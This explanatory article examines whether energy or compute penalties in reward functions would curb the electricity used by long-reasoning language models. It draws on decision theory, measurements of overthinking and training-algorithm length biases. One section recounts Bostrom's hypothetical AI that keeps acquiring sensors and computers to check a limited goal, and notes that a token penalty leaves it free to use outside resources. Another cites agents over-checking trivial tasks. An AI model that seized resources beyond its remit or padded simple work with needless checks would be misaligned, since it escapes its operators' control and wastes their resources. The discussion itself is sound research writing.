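# Energy and compute cost in AI systems' objectives: would it curb the electricity used by long reasoning?

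## Reasoning models, their electricity use and the proposal to charge for it

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working before it answers. The working often runs to thousands of words, and generating it uses electricity even if the user never sees it. Most of these models learned to do this through training that rewarded correct answers regardless of length. One proposal for limiting their electricity use would subtract a penalty for the compute or energy used, so that longer working lowers the reward for the same answer.

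### How a model comes to write long working

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. A model writes its output one token at a time. Each token requires a new pass through the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so longer outputs take more compute.

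A reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. It may try one approach, check a step, drop it and start again. OpenAI's developer guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the company's other current models, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer. It advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output combined. OpenAI hides the trace but bills for it at the same rate as visible output, so a customer can pay for 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) and receive two lines of text.

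*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of where such traces come from. It describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model called R1-Zero. In this method, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better-scoring attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model's behaviour shifts towards whatever raises the score, and anything the score leaves out changes only as a side effect.

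R1-Zero's reward depended almost entirely on the outcome. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that an attempt earned 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a further reward for keeping the working separate from the answer. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its average response also lengthened steadily, although nobody had told the model to write more.

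Some of that extra length evidently helped, but Guo and colleagues report that the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, still reasons more than it needs to on simple questions. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, pointed out to Science News that training rewards every token in a successful attempt, including those in dead ends.

Long traces also use electricity during training, because the model has to write out its practice attempts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models with ordinary and reasoning versions. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the final stages of training took 98,464 kWh for the reasoning version, about 17 times the 5,659 kWh for the ordinary one. Writing the practice attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the reasoning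 version's total for these stages. Shorter attempts would save energy here too, but the saving would be small compared with the 1.5 million kWh that went into the base model both versions share.

### Electricity per answer

Companies that run large models rarely publish how much electricity an answer uses, and the best-known figures are estimates. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, estimates that an ordinary query to a frontier-scale model, with a median output of 300 tokens, uses a median of 0.31 watt-hours (Wh). The middle half of the simulated queries fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For long outputs, with a median of 5,000 tokens, the median rises to 3.91 Wh and the middle half falls between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

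They built the estimate from the hardware up. A node, meaning one server with eight or ten Nvidia H100 chips, draws a certain power and turns out a certain number of tokens per second across all the users it is serving at once. Dividing the length of an answer by that throughput gives the answer's share of the node's time. Multiplying by the node's power gives energy, and a last factor adds cooling and other data-centre overhead:

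energy per query = overhead factor × node power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

A node that draws 7.1 kW (70% of its maximum) and generates 2,300 tokens per second (a figure chosen here to match the median) produces a 300-token answer in 0.13 seconds. With an overhead factor of 1.2, the answer uses about 1.1 kilojoules, or 0.31 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, node power and overhead, took throughput from Nvidia's published benchmarks, and pooled the results for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters each.

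The figure for ordinary queries is well supported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, and Google has reported 0.24 Wh for a typical request to its Gemini apps. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated roughly 0.3 Wh by counting the arithmetic operations behind a 500-token answer and calculating how long a chip would need to perform them.

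The estimate for long queries has less evidence behind it, because the benchmarks stop at 4,000 output tokens. Beyond that, it assumes constant throughput, although real servers tend to slow down, so it is probably too low. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the method gives 10.6 Wh at a median of 5,000 tokens, while the ML.ENERGY benchmark, adjusted to the same hardware, measured 20.9 Wh for answers averaging 11,287 tokens. The two agree at about 2 Wh per thousand tokens. In the version published in *Joule* in 2026, Oviedo and colleagues keep the 0.31 Wh median and say that long reasoning raises energy use more than tenfold.

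The size of the jump depends heavily on the question, so the 13-fold figure does not apply to everything a reasoning model does. When a researcher at Epoch AI informally tried OpenAI's early reasoning models on a small sample of the researcher's own chats, the models produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, an ordinary model of the time.

In household terms, 4 Wh is very little, enough to run a 10-watt LED bulb for 24 minutes. The average American home uses over 28,000 Wh a day, according to Epoch AI, so one long answer uses as much electricity as that home does in about 12 seconds. A hundred long answers a day would add roughly 1.4% to the home's use.

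Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a service answering a billion ordinary queries a day would use about 0.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh) daily. If one query in ten were long, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh, with the long queries using around 60% of it. They expect better models, software and chips to reduce the mixed total to about 0.8 GWh. Even so, a charge for length would have the most scope to save electricity on long answers.

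### The proposal

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, as the emissions from a power station do. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, suggest that reinforcement learning could "incorporate environmental externalities into their reward functions". Models would then learn to be economical with computation and energy as well as accurate. The suggestion takes up a single sentence of a short position paper, which offers no formula and no experiment. It also stands beside stronger measures: enforceable limits on the resources that autonomous systems may use, caps on energy, and taxes. The simplest way to write it down is

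reward = value of the answer − λ × cost

where λ (lambda), the cost coefficient, sets how much reward one unit of cost takes away. The subtracted amount is the cost term.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ for every thousand tokens used, and λ is 0.02. A right answer then earns 0.90 after 5,000 tokens and 0.80 after 10,000. Another thousand tokens of reasoning raise the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than two percentage points. If λ is zero, the reward depends only on the outcome. If λ is 0.2, a right answer after 5,000 tokens earns nothing, the same as giving up at once. The effect therefore depends on the size of λ, which the proposal does not specify.

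A recent experiment suggests that no single weight on energy use will suit every task. *Can We Optimize the Performance-Carbon Emission Break-Even Point?* (2026) adds an estimate of energy use, weighted by λ, to the error that training tries to minimise, which is the same idea with the signs reversed. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the best λ was 0.1 on a set of yes-or-no questions. It was zero on a task of picking answers out of a passage, because the extra term only hindered training. The penalty applies to the energy of each step of computation, not to the number of steps, so the experiment bears only indirectly on long reasoning.

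### Where the charge can sit

A cost term in the training reward changes the model itself, so its reasoning stays shorter after training with no added overhead. A cost term that counts tokens is called a length penalty. The danger is that the model also loses reasoning it needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Step-GRPO* that length penalties "can cripple ability", and contrast them with cutting reasoning short while the model runs, which adds overhead to the system.

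That alternative, a stopping rule, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It monitors the trace as it grows and ends it when more reasoning looks unlikely to help, for instance because the provisional answer has stopped changing. Many such rules have no explicit cost term, but *FrankenReport* (2026) bases its rule on the expected value of computation, which is the expected improvement from one more step of thinking minus the cost of that step. Stopping rules can also go wrong. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines, among other things, whether models continue reasoning after a forced exit and whether the shortened trace still justifies the answer.

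Users can set cruder limits. OpenAI offers a reasoning effort setting, with levels from "none" to "max" on some models, and a hard cap on output tokens. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the user pays for the reasoning and gets no answer.

The charge can also be built into a router, a component that decides which model, or how much reasoning, a query gets. *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the possible savings. A model with half a billion parameters solved a school arithmetic problem using 82 joules, while a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters used 2,864 joules, 35 times as much, to solve it. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model used 638 joules and got it wrong. The router's reward gives every wrong answer a fixed penalty and reduces the reward for a right answer according to how much energy the chosen model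 used compared with the others. A wrong answer therefore can't score higher than a right one by using less energy, which could happen if energy use were simply subtracted from the reward. The router saves no energy on queries that need the large model, and it doesn't reduce waste within that model's reasoning trace.

### What the charge can count

Tokens are the easiest unit to use because the system already counts them exactly, and the total is available as soon as an answer ends. *Route-and-Generate* (2026) trains a router by ranking the correct answers to each question by length in tokens and giving the shortest the highest reward. But a token count treats tokens from large and small models alike, although a very large model uses far more energy to produce each one.

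Price partly corrects for that, since providers usually charge more per token for larger models. Routers that weigh quality against price are well established. *FrankenReport* cites FrugalGPT, which moves a query up to a stronger model only when necessary. But price also reflects the provider's margin and the cost of its chips, and it can change overnight without any change in the electricity used.

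The environmental argument is about joules, which are the hardest quantity to measure. Siddiqui and colleagues read the power draw of their chips every 200 milliseconds and subtracted the chips' idle draw. Their result leaves out the rest of the server and the building's cooling, both of which the 0.31 Wh estimate includes. Anyone who charges for joules has to decide first which equipment to count, and the meaning of λ depends on that decision.

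### Three links

Whether a cost term would curb the electricity used by long reasoning depends on three conditions, and failing any of them could undo the saving. First, the term has to shorten reasoning without losing too many right answers, which is a question for theory and training experiments. Second, shorter reasoning has to save energy roughly in proportion. Only metering can settle this, because hardware and the number of queries a server handles at once also affect the energy used per token. Third, using less energy per answer has to reduce total energy use. Wiesner and colleagues doubt this, because they expect any saving to go straight into more and deeper reasoning.

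Suppose a cost term removes 40% of the tokens and the energy per answer falls by 30%. If people respond to cheaper, faster answers by asking for 50% more of them, total energy consumption rises by 5%.

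## Decision theory: when a reasoner that pays for thought should stop

With a cost term in the reward, more reasoning is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds the penalty for it. Decision theorists worked out rules of this kind decades before reasoning models existed, for people and machines that had to act before they could finish thinking. This field, rational metareasoning (reasoning about how to reason), specifies exactly when a cost term should end a line of thought.

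### Counting the cost of thought

Under classical decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theory assumes that this calculation uses no resources. In 1952 the British statistician I. J. Good distinguished Type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the resources the calculation uses, from Type II rationality, which takes those resources into account. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, credit Good with making the distinction and with bringing it into machine intelligence in a 1968 paper on how a game-playing program should search through possible moves.

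The two standards can differ greatly. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the example of a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, developed the idea for medical emergencies. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) separates the value of a better answer from the harm of waiting for it. In one example, a program must estimate the probability that a patient struggling to breathe in intensive care has a condition with a costly treatment. More computing makes the estimate more precise, but the patient gets worse in the meantime. The net value of computing therefore rises to a peak and then falls, even though the estimate is still improving. If the patient deteriorates faster, a method that gives a rougher answer sooner becomes the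 better choice, and in an extreme emergency a stored default rule is better than either method.

All this requires a measure of the harm done by delay, and *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes a way to get one. A decision maker imagines a treatment that either cures the illness instantly or kills painlessly, then states the risk of death that would make this gamble exactly as good as ordinary treatment after a given delay. The longer the delay, the higher the acceptable risk, and the increase measures the harm of waiting. Horvitz and Rutledge's program, Protos, alternated between working on the medical problem and estimating whether more work was worth the wait. In an urgent respiratory case, it stopped after 20 seconds. When they lowered the harm assigned to delay in the same case, it ran for 40 seconds and made the same recommendation,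 to withhold a dangerous treatment.

### The stopping rule

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its central quantity, the value of computation, around 1990. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, set it out as a metalevel decision process, which describes the thinking itself as a series of choices:

- The states are beliefs, meaning the probabilities the agent currently assigns to whatever matters for its decision.
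- The actions are computations, each of which may change those beliefs, plus one special action that stops the thinking.
- Every computation costs λ.
- Stopping earns the expected value of the best decision available on the agent's current beliefs.

The value of a computation is then

expected value of the decision after thinking further − value of deciding now − cost of the further thinking

The "further thinking" includes this computation and any worthwhile ones that would follow it. The agent picks the computation with the highest value and stops when none has positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to training language models, with tokens as the computations.

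According to Liu's (1999) summary of Russell and Wefald's work, *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a computation can fail this test by taking more time than it is worth or by being unable to make any difference. If every possible result of a check would leave the answer unchanged, and no later step could build on that result, the check has no value, however quick it is or however much confidence it adds. In the less urgent case, Protos stopped at 40 seconds because it had narrowed the probability enough to prove that no further computing could change the recommendation.

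### A worked example

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing, and the chance of a right answer after n thousand tokens of reasoning is

0.9 − 0.5 × 2⁻ⁿ

An immediate answer is right 40% of the time, and reasoning never raises that chance above 90%. The nth thousand tokens add 0.5 × 2⁻ⁿ to the chance, so each thousand adds half as much as the one before. The last column below assumes a price of 0.01 per thousand tokens.

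| Thousands of tokens | Chance of a right answer | Added by the last thousand | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | – | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.2500 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.1250 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.0625 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 0.0313 | 0.829 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.0156 | 0.834 |
| 6 | 0.892 | 0.0078 | 0.832 |
| 7 | 0.896 | 0.0039 | 0.826 |
| 8 | 0.898 | 0.0020 | 0.818 |
| 9 | 0.899 | 0.0010 | 0.809 |

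The fifth thousand tokens adds 0.0156, which is more than the penalty for using them, but the sixth thousand adds only 0.0078, which is less, so the reasoner stops after 5,000 tokens. If the penalty is 0.001 per thousand tokens, it stops after 8,000, because the ninth thousand adds slightly less than 0.001. With no penalty, it never stops, because every further thousand still adds something.

A tenfold difference in the penalty λ moved the stopping point by only 3,000 tokens. The reasoner stops after n thousand tokens, where n is the largest whole number below log₂(0.5/λ). Halving the penalty adds 1,000 tokens, and cutting it to a hundredth, from 0.01 to 0.0001, raises the length from 5,000 to 12,000. When returns fall geometrically like this, the best length changes only with the logarithm of the penalty.

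Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, derive the same relationship for continuous time. If the value of an answer approaches 1 at rate k, and each second costs c, the best time to stop is

ln(k/c) ÷ k

With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, the best time is 9.16 seconds. Doubling c to 0.08 cuts it by 6.93 seconds, or three quarters, to 2.23 seconds, and the net value of thinking drops from 0.23 to 0.02. If c had started at 0.0001, the best time would have been 69 seconds, and doubling c would have removed the same 6.93 seconds, only a tenth. A change in c therefore has a large proportional effect on thinking time when c is already high relative to the gains from thinking, and hardly any when c is very low.

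Harder problems have a smaller k because answers to them improve more slowly. With c at 0.04, the best stopping time is 3.2 seconds for an easy problem with k at 1 and 9.2 seconds for a harder one with k at 0.1. When k is 0.05, the time falls to 4.5 seconds, and when k is 0.04 or below, the best policy is to give up immediately. A single value of c therefore trims waste on easy questions but also makes the hardest ones not worth attempting, which is the right decision only if c is set correctly.

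When a reasoner should stop depends on how the reward accounts for computation. Horvitz's intensive-care example multiplies the value of an answer by a discount that grows with time, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and a thousand more tokens would raise the chance of getting it from 2% to 2.5%. If the reward subtracts 0.01 for those tokens, the reasoner should stop, because the expected gain is only 0.005. If the reward instead discounts the answer's value by 1%, the reasoner should continue, because the expected value still rises from 0.02 to 0.02475.

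### The agent that never stops checking

Good proved in 1967 that when an agent gives up nothing it values to get information, the information never lowers the expected value of its decision, and raises it whenever there is some chance that it will improve the choice. So an agent that gives up no time, energy or anything else it values by computing has no reason to stop while more computing might still settle a doubt.

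In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a very capable AI system has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. The limited goal does not ensure that the system stops, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, or its memory of making the paperclips may be false. Another check might reveal a mistake it could correct, so checking may always have a higher expected utility than halting. Better checks need more sensors and computers, so the system keeps acquiring them, which Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the chapter, makes the same argument with an agent that wants only ten paperclips.

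A cost term limits this incentive but doesn't remove it. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent initially puts the chance of failure at 1%, and each check, with any repair it prompts, halves that chance. If the cost term deducts one millionth per check, the agent makes 13 checks and stops. If success is worth a million instead, it makes 33. In both cases, more certainty would still have some value to the agent, but less than the deduction for another check.

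The bound also depends on what the penalty covers. A penalty on the agent's own tokens leaves it free to build sensors, buy materials or run programs on someone else's computers. A penalty also does not stop an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, if each extra paperclip is worth more to the agent than the resources used to make it. Bostrom's argument is about acquiring resources in general, and a length penalty covers only a small part of that.

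Ordinary AI agents show a much milder form of the problem. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) argues that trying to rule out every possible risk in a trivial task is irrational, because the agent ignores the effort its own thinking takes. The paper measures the excess by comparing the agent's effort with the minimum the task required, so an agent might score five times the minimum. This requires knowing the minimum in advance, which is practical for a set of test tasks but much harder for a new question from a user.

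### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

One objection is that the stopping rule is itself a calculation. If the agent must work out whether each step of thinking is worthwhile, it should also work out whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Horvitz recognized this problem in 1987 and conceded in a footnote that limits on these higher-level calculations have to come from experience or rules of thumb. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem.

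One reply to the regress is to keep the calculation short and count the time it takes. Horvitz and Breese include a fixed time for working out when to stop. In their example it is 0.01 seconds, which is negligible beside 9.16 seconds of thinking. In their more urgent case, where the net value was only 0.02, an overhead of just over a quarter of a second would have cancelled the benefit. The regress therefore does little harm when the rule is simple and there is plenty to gain from thinking. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) similarly argues that optimal metareasoning is intractable, but that some metareasoning can still do better than either extreme.

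Russell and Subramanian look for the best program that a given machine can run across all the situations it will face, rather than the best deliberation for each decision. They call this standard bounded optimality. A program can meet it with a crude stopping rule, because a more refined rule might take too long to run. They construct programs that provably meet the standard for a simple class of machines, and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility.

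Bounded optimality suits models that learn when to stop from a cost term in training, because they don't have to calculate separately whether to continue. But it is a standard to aim for, and training is not guaranteed to reach it.

### Estimating the value of a thought before having it

The rule also requires the agent to estimate a computation's value before carrying it out. This estimate may be based on how much similar computations usually help. Protos, for instance, used information about how quickly its estimates tended to converge. It kept the calculation manageable by comparing only an immediate decision with a decision after one more short burst of computing.

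Looking one step ahead gives the right answer when each computation helps less than the one before, as in the token example, but it can fail badly otherwise. Callaway and colleagues tested this approach on an agent that predicts whether, say, a share price will rise or fall. A right prediction earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each observation favours one outcome or the other.

Suppose the agent starts with no idea of the odds, so that an immediate guess has an expected reward of zero. After one observation, the favoured outcome is two-thirds likely and the expected reward rises to 1/3. A second observation would either strengthen that belief or cancel it, leaving the expected reward at 1/3, so the one-step rule stops after the first. But if the first two observations disagree, a third can break the tie. An agent that plans for this raises its expected reward to 0.4, using an average of 1.33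 further observations. If each observation deducts 0.01 from the reward, the further observations deduct 0.013 on average and add 0.067.

Callaway and colleagues instead learn the stopping policy. The benefit of one more computation underestimates what further thinking could achieve, while the benefit of perfect information overestimates it. Their method takes a weighted mix of the two, subtracts a penalty for computation, and adjusts the weights by trial and error. On the prediction task, it scored 20.3% higher than the one-step rule on average and came within 5.19% of the best possible policy at every penalty they tried. The largest shortfall was at the lowest penalty, 0.001, where long deliberation is most useful. The task allowed at most 29 observations, and the agent could calculate the odds exactly, so it is much easier than deciding when to stop a reasoning trace thousands of tokens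 long.

### How much a price would save

Even with a perfect stopping policy, the size of the saving depends on how quickly the returns to reasoning fall. Horvitz and Breese also solve a case in which returns fall more slowly, as a power of the time spent. If the chance of a right answer after n thousand tokens is 0.9 − 0.5/n, for n of at least 1, the reasoner stops after 22,000 tokens at a price of 0.001 and after 7,000 at a price of 0.01. This tenfold rise in price cuts the length by 68%, compared with 38% in the first example, and lowers accuracy by 4.9 percentage points instead of 1.4.

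The saving depends just as much on how long the model reasoned before the price was introduced. In the first example, with a price of 0.01, a model that usually wrote 20,000 tokens would save 15,000 of them and lose 1.6 points of accuracy. One that wrote 6,000 would save 1,000 and lose 0.8 points, and one that already stopped at 5,000 would save nothing. Decision theory doesn't provide the starting length or the curve, and the prices used here are invented.

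## Why rewarding only right answers leaves waste in the reasoning

How much a cost term could save depends partly on how much of a model's reasoning is unnecessary. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave this excess its usual name, overthinking, in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, and found that models like OpenAI's o1 used far more tokens than ordinary language models on simple problems. Later work has tried to measure overthinking and explain why training doesn't remove it.

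### How much of a trace could go

Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured the surplus by cutting traces short. They collected 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder math problems in five levels of difficulty. They split each trace into steps, kept only the opening steps, and forced the model to answer without further reasoning. A trace's redundancy is the share of its steps that come after the shortest opening from which the model answers correctly. If that opening is 10 steps long in a 50-step trace, the redundancy is 80%.

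Average redundancy was between 61% and 93% for every combination of model and problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the median trace needed only its first step. One problem stated that the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b, and asked for a + b. In the first step, the model established that x can be anything except zero, which makes the answer 0. It spent the other 85 steps deriving this again in different ways and considering whether the logarithm was natural or base 10. By contrast, a problem about converting between number bases needed all 45 of its steps.

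Harder problems leave less to cut, as the averages for MATH-500 show:

| Model | Redundancy, easiest level | Redundancy, hardest level | Steps needed, easiest | Steps needed, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 58.9% | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 84.7% | 1.1 | 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 73.1% | 46.1% | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.9% | 82.6% | 1.0 | 30.5 |

These figures may be too high. The model that wrote the trace also answers from the shortened version, and it may be able to finish the problem without writing anything more. When Zhai and colleagues gave the shortened traces to an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, redundancy was lower, although it stayed above 30% in every combination. In 96% of its traces, Qwen3 could answer from a shorter opening than GPT-4o-mini needed. This difference matters less for electricity use, because text that the original model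 didn't need is still waste. A more serious problem is that the measure takes the shortest opening that gives a right answer, even if a slightly longer one would give a wrong answer, so a lucky guess after one step makes the rest of the trace count as unnecessary.

The grading also looks unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 80% of the MATH-500 problems in this experiment, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of Guo and colleagues' paper, reports 97.3%. The experiment may have marked many right answers as wrong. If so, the traces it analysed as correct are not a fair sample.

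Comparing whole traces gives a more cautious estimate. When DeepSeek-R1 solved the same problem three times, the shortest of the three correct traces was on average 16% shorter than one picked at random. The model wrote these shorter traces without being interrupted, so it could solve the problems at that length.

It is also unsettled which part of a trace is surplus. Zhai and colleagues found most of the surplus towards the end. *Less is Not Worse* reports that most of it is in the middle and that the early and late parts are crucial to a right answer, based on experiments that removed groups of tokens from different places. If the second finding is correct, a model would save more by reasoning more directly than by stopping sooner.

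### Hindsight

The experimenters could check each opening against the right answer, but a model halfway through a problem can't. Suppose its provisional answer is right 80% of the time, and ten more steps of checking would correct half of the errors, raising accuracy to 90%. In 80 of every 90 correct traces, the checking changes nothing, so the measure counts it as redundant. Under the stopping rule, those ten steps could still have been worth taking, because the model couldn't know in advance which traces needed them.

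Zhai and colleagues tried a simple early-stopping rule that ended a trace as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. On DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 traces, it cut the number of words by 68%, from 1,369 to 432, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The model often repeats an intermediate result before using it in the last calculation, so the rule ended traces before they reached the answer.

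A model that stops late can also lose a right answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes two problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination where a model found the solution partway through, moved on to other approaches, and ran out of tokens without answering. After training that taught it when to stop, the model checked its solution once and gave it.

Some of the surplus does seem to be detectable while the model is still reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained models to use their own signs of having finished, according to The Decoder's *study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*. Qwen3-8B's responses fell from 18,342 tokens to 9,183 with no loss of accuracy. So the avoidable waste in that model was large, even if it was smaller than a hindsight test would suggest.

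### Is endless reasoning optimal?

Zhai and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for overthinking. In their model of reasoning, there are three possible actions at each step:

- *Advance* attempts some real progress and succeeds with probability p.
- *Idle* adds text that makes no progress, such as rewording or another check.
- *Stop* ends the trace and gives the answer.

The answer is right if the trace contains at least K successful advances. The reward is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the trace's length. They prove that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal under this reward, and conclude that nobody should train a reasoning model on such a reward alone.

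The theorem is false as stated. A policy that advances until it has K successes and then stops always gets the answer right, so no other policy can earn more reward. It makes K/p attempts on average, which is six when K is 3 and p is 0.5.

The proof wrongly treats the number of successes among a policy's attempts as binomial, like the number of heads in a fixed number of coin tosses. This implies that any policy that stops has some chance of having failed at every attempt. But when a policy stops because it has succeeded, the number of attempts depends on which attempts succeeded. Suppose K is 1, p is 0.5, and the policy stops at its first success, on the third attempt. The binomial formula gives a 12.5% chance that all three attempts failed, even though the third succeeded. Assuming that the model can't detect its own successes doesn't fix the proof, because the supposedly better policy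 it constructs has to detect them in order to continue until it has K.

A weaker result still holds, but it depends on whether the model can tell that its answer is right. A model that can't is in the same position as Bostrom's agent that never stops checking. With K at 3 and p at 0.5, the chance of a right answer is 66% after 6 attempts, 98% after 12 and 99.98% after 20, but it never reaches 100%. This assumes that further reasoning never spoils a solution already found, but on the examination problems in *Know When to Stop*, it sometimes does.

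If the model can detect that it is right, continuing neither raises nor lowers its reward. It earns 1 whether it stops at the third success or a thousand idle steps later, so the reward does not discourage padding.

A cost term affects these two cases differently. If a model can detect when its answer is right, even a tiny penalty removes the padding: at 0.0001 per step, a thousand idle steps reduce the reward by 0.1 and gain nothing. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a reward that shrinks slightly with every token. If the shrinkage is small enough, then within certain restricted classes of policy, some optimal policy has the highest accuracy and, among policies that accurate, the shortest expected length. If a model can't detect when its answer is right, the penalty also lowers its accuracy. In the example above, a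 penalty of 0.01 per attempt makes it best to stop after 12 attempts, which leaves a 2% chance of a wrong answer. Real models are somewhere between these cases, so experiments are needed to find how much accuracy a penalty would sacrifice.

However, if long and short right answers earn the same reward, something else must be making the reasoning traces grow.

### How training favours long wrong answers

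One such push comes from the arithmetic of the training algorithm. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt at a question with the others in its group. The result is called the attempt's advantage:

(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 8 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

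GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Each token of a wrong attempt therefore gets −0.001 if the attempt is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.0001 if it is 10,000 tokens long, so training discourages the tokens of longer failures less. Among right attempts, the tokens of a short one get more encouragement than those of a long one. Over many rounds, this tends to make right answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

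Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source programs they listed for an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where every block of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

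To test the effect of dividing by length, they removed that division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with each version, rewarding only right answers. Responses grew longer under both as the model improved. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers on five benchmarks substantially shorter. Some of the growth therefore accompanied better reasoning, and some was a side effect of the formula. Correcting the formula removes that side effect without a cost term. In an experiment that adds a length penalty to ordinary GRPO, the penalty may therefore appear to cause a reduction in length that correcting the formula would have produced anyway.

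The size and even the direction of the bias depend on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the bias's effect in GRPO "not very significant", because the contributions of right and wrong attempts generally balance. In GSPO, a related algorithm, right attempts come to outweigh wrong ones and responses get shorter. The push towards longer responses should be strongest on hard questions, where most attempts fail.

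PPO is also biased towards longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive, unless one of its settings is at its maximum of 1, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows mathematically. That setting usually defaults to 0.95, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Wrong attempts seem to cause the extra length in other methods too. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler kind of training produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong attempts than when it used only right ones.

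Measurements of trained models fit this account but don't prove it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers from a small model trained with GRPO tended to be longer than right ones. Hard questions could produce the same pattern without any bias, since they take more work and the model gets more of them wrong.

A training run in *Residual Advantage* (2026) is more informative for designing a cost term. Its reward penalised length only when the answer was right. Right answers grew longer but stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones were mostly between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the maximum allowed. This was a single run of one model with 4 billion parameters, but the gap is large. If half the answers were wrong, those answers would account for at least 69% of the tokens, and the penalty would not apply to them.

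### Growth during DeepSeek-R1's training

R1-Zero is the best-known case of a model's reasoning traces growing longer under a reward for right answers. The only firm limit on length was a cap, which *DeepSeek-R1* reports was 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 after that. Response length and accuracy both jumped when the cap doubled. The old cap had evidently been preventing some useful reasoning, along with whatever waste came with it.

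DeepSeek's choice of algorithm, GRPO, may also have removed a constraint on response length. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. PPO subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, so it adds up over a long response and may act as an unintended length penalty. GRPO applies it outside the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions this difference as a reason PPO might prevent responses from getting longer.

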